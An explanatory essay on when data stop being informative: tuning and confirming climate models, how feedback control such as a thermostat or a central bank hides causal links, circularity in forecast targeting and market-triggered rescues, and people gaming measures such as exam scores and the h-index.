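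The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that double-counting, which means using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it, is entirely proper on a Bayesian account. Tuning compares versions of a model by how probable each one makes the data, and the versions that make the data more probable are confirmed relative to the rest. Steele and Werndl expect little dispute over this.

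They also defend a more controversial claim, that data used to tune two general models can still support one over the other. To find how probable a general model makes the data, one averages over all its versions, weighting each by its probability before the data came in. One general model can be better supported than another because its versions fit better on average, or because the versions that fit were more plausible to begin with.

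In the toy case, the plausibility of each model's aerosol value can help us choose between the models if we have other evidence about aerosols. Suppose chemical measurements, made without using the temperature record, give 3 to 1 odds that the cooling is 1 rather than 2. The low-sensitivity model needs a cooling of 1, so it gives the observed warming a probability of 75%. The high-sensitivity model needs a cooling of 2, so it gives 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of low sensitivity. The observed warming of 1.0 K has therefore both fixed the aerosol value in each model and favoured one model over the other.

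Steele and Werndl give a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann as an example of better fit. One group of models included both natural and human influences on the climate, and another included only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the climate sensitivity and aerosol forcing in both groups and compared the results with past temperatures. All the best-fitting versions came from the group with both kinds of influence. The same records also halved the likely range of aerosol forcing, from between 0 and −3 watts per square metre to between 0 and −1.5. No permitted setting made the models with only human influences fit as well, so tuning could fail to produce the match.

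The use-novelty view is right about someone who hears only that a tuned model gives 1.0 K. They learn nothing about the model's sensitivity, because the modeller could have reached 1.0 K with either value. Steele and Werndl are right about someone who also hears that the modeller had to set the cooling to 2 to get this match. Measurements favour 1, so the value required is evidence against the model. Hourdin and colleagues therefore sensibly advise modellers to describe how far they used the warming record, and to report every occasion on which they had to push a parameter to its limits. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, likewise consider it essential to know the targets, so that people do not mistake a fit to known data for a skilful prediction, or the reverse.

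Steele and Werndl do not defend literally counting the same evidence twice. They recommend using it once, starting from probabilities that do not already include it. In the toy case, someone who began with even odds should end up 75% confident of low sensitivity. Multiplying the odds by the same ratio again would raise this to 90% with no new information. People can make this mistake without noticing, for instance if the aerosol estimate they treat as independent came from fitting the temperature record.

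### What each side means by confirmation

Worrall accepts that data can support a specific theory built from them within a general framework that scientists already accept. He denies that the data then support the framework itself, because a framework gains support only by passing a test, and one that could have fit any result has passed none. For Steele and Werndl, data confirm one hypothesis over another whenever they are more probable under it, regardless of whether the hypothesis or the data came first. A framework that could fit any result spreads its probability over many results, so each has a low probability and whichever occurs adds little support. The two views therefore lead to similar advice in the clearest cases. They disagree when a framework could have fit several results but made the observed one more likely than its rival did.

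Mayo takes a third position. According to Steele and Werndl, she judges evidence by whether the data tested the hypothesis severely, and prior use of the data does not always prevent that. For example, a detective who uses a fingerprint to pick out a suspect can reasonably cite it as evidence too, because it would probably have matched nobody else.

Confirmation in Steele and Werndl's sense is also weaker than the word suggests. A ratio of 3 favours one model over one rival, and both may be wrong. To know whether the data favour a model over every alternative, one would need to know how probable the data would be if none of the known models were adequate, which is hard to calculate. Some climate scientists also doubt that we can learn much from past temperatures about a future climate unlike any on record. Steele and Werndl take both worries seriously, but point out that reserving some past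 data for a separate test would not remove either.

Cross-validation, a common statistical method, gives the use-novelty view some support. An analyst tunes a model on part of the data, scores its predictions for the rest, and repeats the process with other parts left out. Every observation is used for both tuning and testing, but never in the same round. This helps because a flexible model can fit accidents in the data. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points at different dates, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence for the curve, but its error on a point left out can be large. Neural networks fitted to training data have the same problem. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that classical hypothesis testing also double-counts, but that cross-validation supports parts of the intuition against double-counting.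 In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the usual intuitions about novelty and double-counting "too crude" rather than false.

Cross-validation is hard to apply to the warming record. The toy case has a single observation, so holding it out would leave nothing to tune to. The real record has many years, but neighbouring years resemble each other, and the developers have seen all of them. Even if the team left the years after 1970 out of the final tuning, those years would already have influenced its choice of cloud formulas.

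### Screening models by their warming

In the latest round of the international project that compares climate models, some models simulated too much warming for recent decades. Averaging all the models would have exaggerated future warming, so the IPCC gave less weight to those that overpredicted the recent trend. The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* describes a simpler rule that other researchers proposed later, which keeps only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C. The transient climate response is the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled.

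The rule is a reasonable way to use evidence from outside the models, and the surviving models can still be informative about rainfall or regional differences. But their agreement on the transient response is not further evidence for the range, because they would agree just as well if the true value were 2.5 °C. The range has only a 66% chance of containing the true value, so the screened models leave out possibilities with a combined probability of about one third. Hourdin and colleagues had warned that a consensus on particular measures could narrow the spread of models in this way, which "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it."

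Accepted values can also enter a model much earlier. One of the six American centres limited its model's aerosol cooling to 1.5 watts per square metre, and Schmidt and colleagues told a reviewer that the centre had taken this limit from IPCC guidance. If such a model's aerosol cooling falls within the accepted range, the result does not independently support that range.

The post says screening is acceptable as a stopgap, but warns that developers may start tuning their models to fall within the range. The overnight runs in Hamburg suggest that such tuning would be practical. Under a single test of global warming, a model with a poor cloud formula and many adjustable coefficients could pass while one with a sounder formula and fewer coefficients fails. The post argues that it would be better to set minimum standards on several measures, with no extra credit for exceeding them, so that developers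 have less reason to overtune for any one.

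## Does a quantity held on target by feedback become uninformative?

Heating a room weakens the link between its thermometer and the weather outside, and a thermostat almost removes it by turning the heating up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. This is feedback control, which continually adjusts a quantity to cancel disturbances and hold it at a target. The thermometer reads 20 °C in both mild and freezing weeks, so someone who looks only at it learns almost nothing about the weather or how hard the boiler is working.

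Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, applied this image to American inflation. He wrote that inflation behaved like the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate until the mid-1980s, and as if the room had a reasonably good one afterwards. His explanation starts from the identity MV = Py, where the quantity of money times its velocity (how often people spend each dollar) equals the price level times output. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve must slow money growth when velocity rises and speed it up when velocity falls. By Friedman's figures, it kept money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, then let it reach 7.5% a year while velocity fell. Inflation stayed low throughout, so anyone who compared only money and prices would have seen money growth more than double with no apparent effect.

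### The pedal, the hill and the speed

Nick Rowe, a Canadian economist, used a car as the example in a blog post that the political scientist Henry Farrell quoted at length in the Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver press the accelerator on every climb and ease off on every descent, while the speed stays constant. The passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed. If the driver is good, speed has zero correlation with either one, and the small changes in speed that remain come from things she can't see in advance, such as gusts of wind. If a worse driver presses harder on each climb but not hard enough, the car slows down whenever the pedal goes down, so the correlation between pedal and speed has the wrong sign.

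Farrell thinks political campaigns may work the same way. Campaign staff respond to changing conditions, so their efforts can seem useless, or can correlate with defeat, even when the candidate would have done worse without them.

An obvious remedy is to record the hills as well, and use regression to separate their effect from the pedal's. Rowe says this fails. With a perfect driver the pedal and the hill move exactly together, so no regression can separate them, and with an imperfect one the analyst is only estimating the driver's errors. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches a different answer in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). In his example, a householder measures the temperature outside and sets the cooling to match:

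inside = outside − cooling + random fluctuations

cooling = outside − target + householder's errors

Substituting the second line into the first cancels the outside temperature, so the inside temperature has no correlation with it. But a regression of the inside temperature on both the outside temperature and the cooling still finds their true effects, +1 and −1, provided the householder makes some errors, because those errors vary the cooling independently of the outside temperature.

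Shalizi is right about his example, in which the errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the house. Rowe's warning applies when the controller responds to something the analyst hasn't recorded. Suppose the householder also turns up the cooling when the sun comes through the windows, and the analyst has no data on sunshine. If these adjustments vary as much as the householder's errors do, the regression's estimate will be only half the true effect of the cooling. If the householder makes no errors, the estimate will be zero.

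### Where the information goes

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller to see what correlations it produces. The simulation has four variables: the controlled variable P, the target R, the controller's output O, and the disturbance D, which covers everything else that affects P. In a heated house, these would be the room temperature, the thermostat setting, the heating and the weather. Two equations connect them:

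rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The controller senses only the controlled variable, P. Its output keeps rising while P is below the target and keeps falling while P is above it. Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, which lets the controller cancel a sudden disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. He then let the disturbance, D, vary smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second for 1,000 simulated seconds. D varied 23.2 times as much as P.

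| Pair of variables | Does one directly affect the other? | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 | about 0 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 | 0.001 bits |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 | 4.5 bits |

The last column uses the formula for two quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. The two pairs with a direct causal link therefore show no detectable correlation, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated, so the fuel bill is a good guide to the weather.

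A passive object, such as a ball in a bowl, comes to rest further up the side when the wind pushing it is stronger, so its position shows how strong the wind is. But the controller has an energy source and keeps working until the displacement is gone.

The controller's output follows the disturbance almost exactly, even though its only input is P, which has almost no correlation with the disturbance. This is possible because each value of P carries very little information about the disturbance, but the sequence of values carries a lot. With R at 0, the output is −100 times the running total of P, so the controller adds up tiny errors until they amount to a good estimate of the disturbance. An observer with an equally fine and accurate record of P could do the same sum, but not one who takes only occasional readings. Kennaway shows the effect of infrequent sampling with a capacitor, in which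 the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. When he sampled a randomly varying voltage and its current at long intervals, all the mutual information between them disappeared.

Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, meaning that causally connected variables will also be correlated unless the structure of the causal diagram rules it out. The usual defence is that two effects would cancel exactly only by a rare coincidence. Kennaway argues that a control system produces this cancellation systematically, because that is its function.

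### Is a steady speed evidence about the pedal?

The physicist Jason Smith thinks people make too much of the thermostat argument. In *Milton Friedman's Thermostat, redux* (2019), he imagines asking Friedman's ghost how anybody knew that the pedal was worth looking at. He argues that the story about the driver is unnecessary if there is separate evidence that the pedal affects the speed, and circular if there isn't. He prefers the simpler explanation, that the pedal has no effect. When the ghost cites hyperinflation as evidence that monetary policy matters, Smith doubts that inflation of 100% can teach us much about inflation of 2%.

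Smith is right that a steady speed doesn't support the theory that pedals work. The speed would be steady if a skilled driver were cancelling the effect of the hills, and also if neither pedals nor hills had any effect, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is 1. For the same reason, the steady speed isn't evidence against the theory that pedals work, which is all Rowe claimed. Occam's razor favours the simpler theory, that neither has any effect, only while both theories predict the same things, and their predictions differ once the driver takes her foot off the pedal.

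The passenger also has evidence that Smith's objection omits. The driver moves the pedal as the hills change, which would be odd if experience had taught the driver that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed. This is weaker evidence for a central bank, because its reactions show what its staff believe about the economy, and they may be wrong. Friedman had better evidence from the decades before 1985, when control was poor and inflation varied widely. Even a comparison with those decades is open to dispute, since many central banks improved at about the same time, and he had to argue that a shared change in economic theory was responsible.

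One of Smith's commenters pointed out that successful prevention always invites his objection. For example, programmers corrected date errors in computer systems before the year 2000, little went wrong, and some people concluded there had never been any danger.

### Is the thermostat's temperature still a good measure?

Davies's *goodhart as epistemologist* uses the thermostat as an example of a target that remains a good measure. Yet a display that shows 20 °C every day seems no more useful than one that is stuck. Both claims are correct because they concern different things.

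The mutual information between a quantity X and its measure Y can never exceed the uncertainty about X before anyone takes a reading:

I(X;Y) ≤ H(X)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures that uncertainty in bits. Suppose an unheated cabin is too cold on half of all days. A perfect thermometer then supplies one bit a day about whether the cabin is too cold. If someone installs heating and the cabin is too cold only when it fails, on one day in 100, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The thermometer can then supply only 0.08 bits a day on average, because the owner is already almost sure that the cabin is warm enough. But on a day when the heating fails, the low reading supplies log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. A thermometer jammed at 20 would supply no information on any day, including that one.

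In the causal diagram, feedback on the temperature changes the probability of each temperature but not the probability of each reading at a given temperature. Setting a reading by hand does the opposite. So feedback doesn't change the thermometer's likelihood ratios, although they now apply to different starting odds. Suppose an imperfect thermometer gives a low reading on 99% of days when the room is cold and on 1% of other days, a likelihood ratio of 99. In the unheated cabin, where the odds of cold start even, a low reading makes it 99% likely that the room is cold. In the heated cabin the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same reading raises the probability only to 50%.

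Davies's defence has one important gap, because a thermostat acts on its sensor's reading and not on the temperature itself. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the heating will hold the display at 20 and the room at 18. Suppose the temperature in an unheated room has a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The reading then supplies about 3.3 bits of information about the room's temperature. With perfect feedback, the reading never changes and so supplies none, even though the room's temperature, which is what people care about, is ten times steadier than before. That temperature still varies by exactly as much as the sensor's error, but only a second thermometer outside the loop can show this.

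### Disturb it and watch

Disturbing a quantity and watching both the number and how hard the controller works can show why the number is steady. If someone opens a window in winter and the display barely moves but the boiler works harder, the temperature is under control. If neither changes, either the open window makes no difference or the sensor isn't responding. Switching the boiler off or turning the dial can settle which. In a second simulation, Kennaway varied the target as well as the disturbance. The controlled variable then had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.031 with the disturbance. So a working thermometer in a well-heated house tells us a lot about where someone has set the dial.

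Kennaway notes that when an experimenter changes one thing in a control system and a second thing doesn't respond, the lack of response may be a sign that the two are causally connected, although it would normally suggest that they aren't.

Nobody can switch off a central bank to see what effect it has, but sometimes a controller reaches its limit. On a very steep hill, the driver may hold the pedal to the floor and still slow down. Rowe thought this confirms that the pedal works, because it means she would have pressed further if she could. *Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012) quotes him comparing this to interest rates at zero, which a central bank can't cut further. Once the pedal is on the floor, the driver can no longer hold the speed steady, so it depends on the slope again and becomes informative about the hill.

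### The hidden Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when the economy runs above its normal capacity and fall when it runs below. In recent decades it became hard to find in national data, and some economists concluded that it had weakened or disappeared. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) showed that a competent central bank would make the curve hard to find in the data even if it were as strong as ever.

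Their argument depends on the kind of shock. A surge in demand raises output and inflation together, which would reveal the Phillips curve, but a central bank can cancel both effects by raising interest rates. A jump in costs, such as oil prices, raises inflation at any given level of output. The bank can't cancel that without causing a recession, so it accepts somewhat higher inflation and lower output. Once it has removed the effects of demand shocks, the data mostly show high inflation when output is low.

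In a simple version of the model, let π be the gap between inflation and its target, x the gap between output and its normal level, and u a cost shock. The Phillips curve is

π = κx + u

and the bank tries to keep π² + λx² as small as possible, where λ is the weight it gives to output. Its best choice always satisfies

π = −(λ/κ)x

Suppose κ is 0.5 and λ is 0.25. After a cost shock of 1, the bank accepts output 1 point below normal and inflation half a point above target, and a shock of −1 does the reverse. An analyst who plots the two results gets a line with a slope of −0.5, although the true curve has a slope of +0.5. The analyst's line is informative about the bank, because its slope depends on the weight the bank gives to output.

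McLeay and Tenreyro looked for the Phillips curve in data from American metropolitan areas, where monetary policy couldn't mask it. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a boom in a single city. They found a steeper curve in the metropolitan data than in the national figures.

### When the target is a forecast

The longer a controller's actions take to work, the more gently it has to respond. Kennaway's controller stays stable only if k is less than about 1 divided by the delay. Friedman put the delay between money and prices at about two years. A central bank that waited for inflation to move would always be late, so central banks act on forecasts. In the 1990s, several economists proposed that central banks use the private sector's forecasts, either from professional forecasters or from the price of a futures contract tied to inflation.

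Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a basic problem with this. They asked whether the policy is compatible with a rational-expectations equilibrium, a situation in which people make the best forecasts they can from what they know, including how the central bank will behave. Their own model has slow-moving prices and shocks to both supply and demand, but a much simpler one is enough to show the difficulty. Let

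inflation = 2 + s − i

where 2% is the target, s is a shock that forecasters can see and the bank can't, and i is the amount by which the bank tightens policy.

1. Forecasters know s and can work out what the bank will do, so their forecast is 2 + s − i.
2. The bank chooses i by looking only at this forecast.
3. Suppose the policy succeeds completely, so that the forecast is 2 whatever the shock.
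4. The bank then sees the same forecast every time, and has to choose the same i every time. Call it 0.
5. But if i is always 0, the best forecast is 2 + s, which equals 2 only when there is no shock. This contradicts step 3.

The policy counts as successful only if the forecast stays at 2, but then the bank can't use the forecast to decide what to do. Kennaway's controller avoids this problem because it never holds its quantity exactly on target, so it always has small errors to add up.

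Suppose the bank also allows small errors, and tightens by nine times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 2. If the shock is 1, the forecast will be 2.1, because the bank will respond with 0.9. The bank can multiply the gap of 0.1 by ten to recover the shock, so the forecast is still fully informative. If the bank instead tightens by 99 times the gap, the forecast should be 2.01. But if forecasters round to the nearest tenth, no forecast they can publish will come true. If they publish 2.0, the bank will do nothing and inflation will be 3. If they publish 2.1, the bank will tighten by 9.9 and inflation will be −6.9.

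Bernanke and Woodford likewise found that coming close to strict targeting is likely to have undesirable results, and that wider classes of rules based on forecasts are prone to indeterminacy, meaning that many different sets of expectations would each be self-fulfilling. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

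### Replies from Svensson and the market monetarists

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson had proposed a version of forecast targeting that avoids the circle. The bank makes its own forecast from its own model and data, and chooses the policy that puts this forecast on target. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, points out that Bernanke and Woodford had little objection to this. In the simple model, the bank estimates s directly and sets i equal to it. Private forecasts may then stay at 2% as well, but this does no harm because the bank doesn't use them to estimate s. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, lists the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand among those that work in roughly this way. Because the bank always brings its forecast back to 2%, readers can't use that forecast to tell what shocks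 the bank expects. They can learn more from the path of interest rates that the bank thinks it will need.

The market monetarists, who want central banks to target growth in total spending (nominal GDP), are less willing to leave the forecast to the bank's staff. Scott Sumner, the best known of them, suggested in 1995 that the Federal Reserve use the price of nominal GDP futures as a guide. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2009), he acknowledged that Bernanke and Woodford had criticised this approach for its "circularity problem". His opponent, James Hamilton, had argued that the price of the futures would be much more informative than the number traded. The reverse could be true under a target. If the bank fixes the price, traders who expect spending to exceed the target will buy and those who expect it to fall short will sell, so their net position can still vary with s.

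Woolsey (2013), in *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem*, accepts that the price would stay at the Fed's target, and connects this with Goodhart's law. He thinks it becomes a problem if a mechanical rule ties the bank's actions to movements in that price. His earlier post also disputes the assumption that all private forecasters know the true model and have the right information. If they did, he says, the bank could hire one of them. He argues that everyone has only part of the information and they disagree, so the bank should combine its own forecast with theirs.

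Woolsey is right that disagreement gives the bank more to look at than an average. But if the bank responds only to the average and holds it at 2%, the contradiction remains. Trading positions are a better answer, although they also depend on how much money traders have and how much risk they will take. If traders trust the bank to hit its target, they can't expect to profit from trading, so they have little reason to reveal what they know.

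Morris and Shin (2005) describe the general dilemma as one between managing market prices and learning from them. A central bank that manages them too well will see "merely its own reflection". The dilemma would disappear if the bank already knew everything. Orphanides makes a similar point about private expectations, which add nothing if they are rational, because they just combine economic variables the policymaker already has. But if people are still learning how the economy works, their expectations shift over time in ways those variables don't capture, and the policymaker can learn from them.

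### Prices that trigger a rescue

The same circularity can arise when nobody targets the price. On Knowledge at Wharton, the finance professor Itay Goldstein explains that regulators want to see a very low price before they intervene in a bank such as Citibank. If investors expect the rescue, the price may not fall that far, and regulators lose their signal.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyse this with a board deciding whether to replace a chief executive. Suppose that investors know what the firm will be worth if the board does nothing, and that a replacement would add 4 to its value. Replacing a chief executive is costly for the directors personally (Bond and colleagues cite an average estimate of 5.6% of the firm's value), so the directors want to act only if the firm would otherwise be worth less than 10.

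| Value if the board does nothing | Does the board act? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 9 |
| 8 | Yes | 12 |
| 9 | Yes | 13 |
| 12 | No | 12 |
| 13 | No | 13 |
| 15 | No | 15 |

A price of 12 could mean a firm worth 12 that needs no help, or a firm worth 8 whose investors expect the board to step in. Prices of 9 and 15 remain clear, so the price is uninformative only around where the board has to decide.

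If the directors know nothing except the price, no equilibrium exists. Suppose that two firms of different value have the same price. The directors can't tell them apart and must treat them alike, so the better firm is still worth more and its price would be higher. Every value must therefore have its own price. But then the directors can read the value from the price and will act exactly when they want to, which gives the firms worth 8 and 12 the same price, which is a contradiction. Bond and colleagues suggest that in a real market, dealers would stop quoting prices for firms in this range because they would lose money.

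The directors can avoid this problem if they have information of their own. Suppose their estimate of the firm's value is never wrong by more than 1.5, and a price of 12 means the firm is worth either 8 or 12. Their estimate will be between 6.5 and 9.5 if the firm is worth 8, and between 10.5 and 13.5 if it is worth 12, so they can always tell which it is. If the estimate can be wrong by 3, the two ranges overlap and the equilibrium disappears. When the estimate is only just accurate enough, the market may settle into another equilibrium in which the directors intervene too often.

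A share price can become uninformative when a regulator's expected intervention pushes it back up after bad news, as a thermostat does with temperature. If the intervention instead lowers the value of the shares, as when the regulator forces a bank to sell its assets cheaply, bad news and the expected intervention both push the price down. Each underlying value then has its own price, so the regulator can infer the value from the price alone.

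Researchers who study such markets face the same problem as the passenger in the car. If boards respond to prices and prices anticipate the response, a simple comparison will show only a weak relationship between low prices and intervention, even if boards watch prices closely. Traders also gather less information when they have less to gain from it. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) shows that a government can sometimes do best by committing in advance to rely less on market prices, because this protects the information they contain.

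## What happens to a measure when the people measured can game it?

The people being measured can also change the number. Borrowers open and close accounts to raise their credit scores, website owners tailor their pages to search engines, and sellers on Amazon pay for fake reviews. This is gaming, which is effort by those measured that raises the measure without raising the underlying quantity to match. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category covers it, as does Campbell's phrase "corruption pressures". A gamed score still depends partly on the underlying quantity, unlike a reading that someone has set by hand. How much information it keeps depends mainly on how much the amount of gaming varies from person to person.

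### Quality and gaming ability in one number

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Frankel and Kartik analyse people who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them. Their gaming ability determines how hard it is for them to do better than that. Frankel and Kartik use the term broadly to include skill at manipulation, willingness to cheat, and how much a person privately gains from a better result.

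Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version in which the two traits add up. In words, it is

score = quality + stakes × gaming ability

where quality is the natural action, and the stakes are higher when a good score is worth more or is easier to manipulate. The multiplication follows from how people weigh costs against benefits. Suppose each extra point is worth s to an applicant, and raising her score b points above its natural level costs her b²/(2g), where g is her gaming ability. The next point then costs b/g. She keeps going until this equals s, so she adds s × g points.

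Suppose Ana has a quality of 2 and a gaming ability of 0.5, while Ben has a quality of 1 and a gaming ability of 1.5. With no stakes, Ana scores 2 and Ben scores 1. At stakes of 1 they both score 2.5, and at stakes of 2 Ben leads by 4 to 3, although neither person's quality has changed.

If quality has a variance of 1 across a population, gaming ability has a variance of 0.25, and the two are independent, the variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 × stakes². If both traits follow a bell curve, the formula used for Kennaway's controller converts each share of the variance into bits.

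| Stakes | Variance due to quality | Variance due to gaming | Share due to quality | Information about quality | Information about gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | unlimited | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.08 bits | 1.66 bits |

The first row has no limit because the score equals quality to any number of decimal places. As the stakes rise, the score becomes a better guide to who can game it and a worse guide to quality. Frankel and Kartik prove this under much more general assumptions than the table's.

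They also point out that showing a score to more people can make it less useful to those who already had it. If landlords start checking credit scores, for example, borrowers have more to gain from a high one, so they game it harder. The bank then learns less about who will repay than it did when only the bank checked the scores.

### When everyone games equally

Now suppose that everyone has a gaming ability of 1. At stakes of 6, every score is 6 points higher than it would be without gaming. Gaming adds nothing to the variance, so quality still accounts for all of it, and anyone who knows about the shift can subtract 6 to recover the original scores. Someone who doesn't know about it will still rank people correctly, but will wrongly conclude that they have all improved since the stakes were low. In this model, scores lose information only when some people game more than others.

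Even if everyone games a measure equally, the gaming can destroy information by pushing many people to the top of the scale, as with the reading test on which most of the class got full marks.

Gaming can also do harm without destroying any information. Hennessy (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describes statisticians who anticipate gaming and correct for it. The people measured game anyway, because the correction would make an honest score look worse than it is. The statisticians still get their information, but the people measured waste time and money on futile gaming.

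The table also assumes that quality and gaming ability are unrelated. If better candidates tend to be better at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5, the score at stakes of 2 accounts for 75% of the variation in quality instead of 50%. If the correlation is −0.5, it accounts for only 25%. With that negative correlation, the score's correlation with quality falls to zero at stakes of 4 and to about −0.19 at stakes of 6, where a high score is weak evidence of low quality. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang described, but here it occurs without any extreme values, because weaker candidates tend to be better at gaming.

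### Why a costly signal can keep working

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, people also put effort into looking good, yet the signal can reveal their quality completely. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful. An able student needs 1 unit of effort to earn it, a less able student needs 3, and graduates receive extra pay worth 2 units of effort. Only able students find the degree worthwhile, so employers can tell the two kinds apart. If the extra pay rises to 4 units, the less able students will want the degree too. Employers can then separate the two groups again by asking for a degree that takes twice the work, which is 2 units for able students and 6 for the others.

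Employers can infer ability from an exam score if abler students always need less effort to get a higher score. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a second trait also affects how much effort a score takes. For example, a less able student with an excellent private tutor may need less effort to do well on a harder exam than an abler student without one. Making the exam harder then doesn't separate them by ability, because a single score can't show whether ability or tutoring produced it.

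### Brazil's entrance exam

Whether the ability to game a score is noise depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested this with the ENEM, a national exam that Brazil created to measure high school performance. From 2009 to 2017, selective federal universities gradually replaced their own entrance tests with the ENEM. They switched at different times, and about 80% of their students came from the university's own state, so the exam mattered much more to pupils in some states and years than in others. Reyes and colleagues compared the results of roughly 2.5 million final-year pupils at schools where most pupils would have taken the exam anyway.

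When a state's federal universities went from filling none of their places through the ENEM to filling all of them that way, the score gap between private and public schools grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9% of its previous size. Private pupils' scores rose and public pupils' scores hardly changed. The gap grew most, by 0.18 standard deviations, between public schools and private schools that built their curriculum around entrance exams. These results are what critics of such exams would expect if richer pupils were buying better preparation.

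But the change in stakes also made the scores a better guide to how students would do at university. Their correlation with still being enrolled three years later rose by 23%, and their correlation with graduating within five years rose by 62%, although both had started low. Scores also became more predictive among students on the same courses, so the result isn't just due to high scorers getting into better courses. The evidence on earnings was inconclusive, because many of the students had not yet started work.

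One possible explanation is that pupils with nothing at stake hadn't tried very hard, but Reyes and colleagues could not observe effort. They found that private pupils improved on a wide range of skills, and tended to improve more on those that best predicted success at university. This suggests preparation taught them something useful, or revealed who was good at learning.

The result is compatible with *Muddled Information*, which predicts only that high stakes obscure the natural action. Suppose a university wants natural ability plus twice the pupil's gaming ability, because gaming ability reflects persistence and a capacity to learn. With the same variances as before, the share of the variation in this combination that the score accounts for rises from 50% at stakes of 0 to 100% at stakes of 2, then falls to 80% at stakes of 6. Reyes and colleagues still see a drawback, because the exam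 that gives universities better information also favours advantaged pupils more than before.

### Do citation counts still track a scientist's reputation?

The h-index summarizes a scientist's published work in a single number. It is the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each, so someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005, and it now influences hiring, promotion and funding.

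Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, took 1,000 highly cited researchers from each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers once by h-index and once by number of major awards received, such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is based on how much more often two rankings put a pair of people in the same order than in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

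In physics data from the citation database Scopus, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then dropped to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields and both databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with an average τ of 0.32 for predictions from 2004 and 0.24 for those from 2014.

This is evidence that the h-index has lost information about reputation, at least among highly cited scientists, but it isn't evidence of gaming. Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because large scientific consortia list all their members on every paper, and each member gets full credit for each citation. The size of a scientist's collaborations therefore affects the h-index much as gaming ability does in the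 model, even if nobody joins a consortium to raise a score.

Dividing each paper's citations among its authors before calculating the h-index largely solves the problem. The average τ for this version, which Koltun and Hafner call h-frac, was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. So the citation records still contained the information that the h-index had lost. Giant consortia don't fully explain the loss, because τ for the h-index still declined strongly when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper.

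The choice of sample may also have contributed. Koltun and Hafner picked people who were highly cited when they collected the data in 2020. This narrows the range of citations more in 2019 than in 1990, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation. The steady result for h-frac suggests that the sample can't explain everything, but h-frac depends less on the total citations used to choose it. Awards are also an imperfect standard, since committees may have changed what they reward. The comparison doesn't show that science itself got worse.

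### State tests and the national test

American states test nearly all their pupils every year and use the results to hold schools to account. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils in each state, with little at stake for their schools. If pupils have really improved, scores on both tests should rise.

The testing researcher Daniel Koretz compared Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test with those on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). From 1992 to 1994, scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP, and Koretz concluded that the state gains were "bogus". He reported a similar pattern in Texas in the 1990s, where minority pupils gained much more on the state test than on NAEP. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* examined the Texas scores, partly by using results from three other tests given to pupils in 20 elementary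 schools, and its findings raised "serious questions" about whether the gains were valid.

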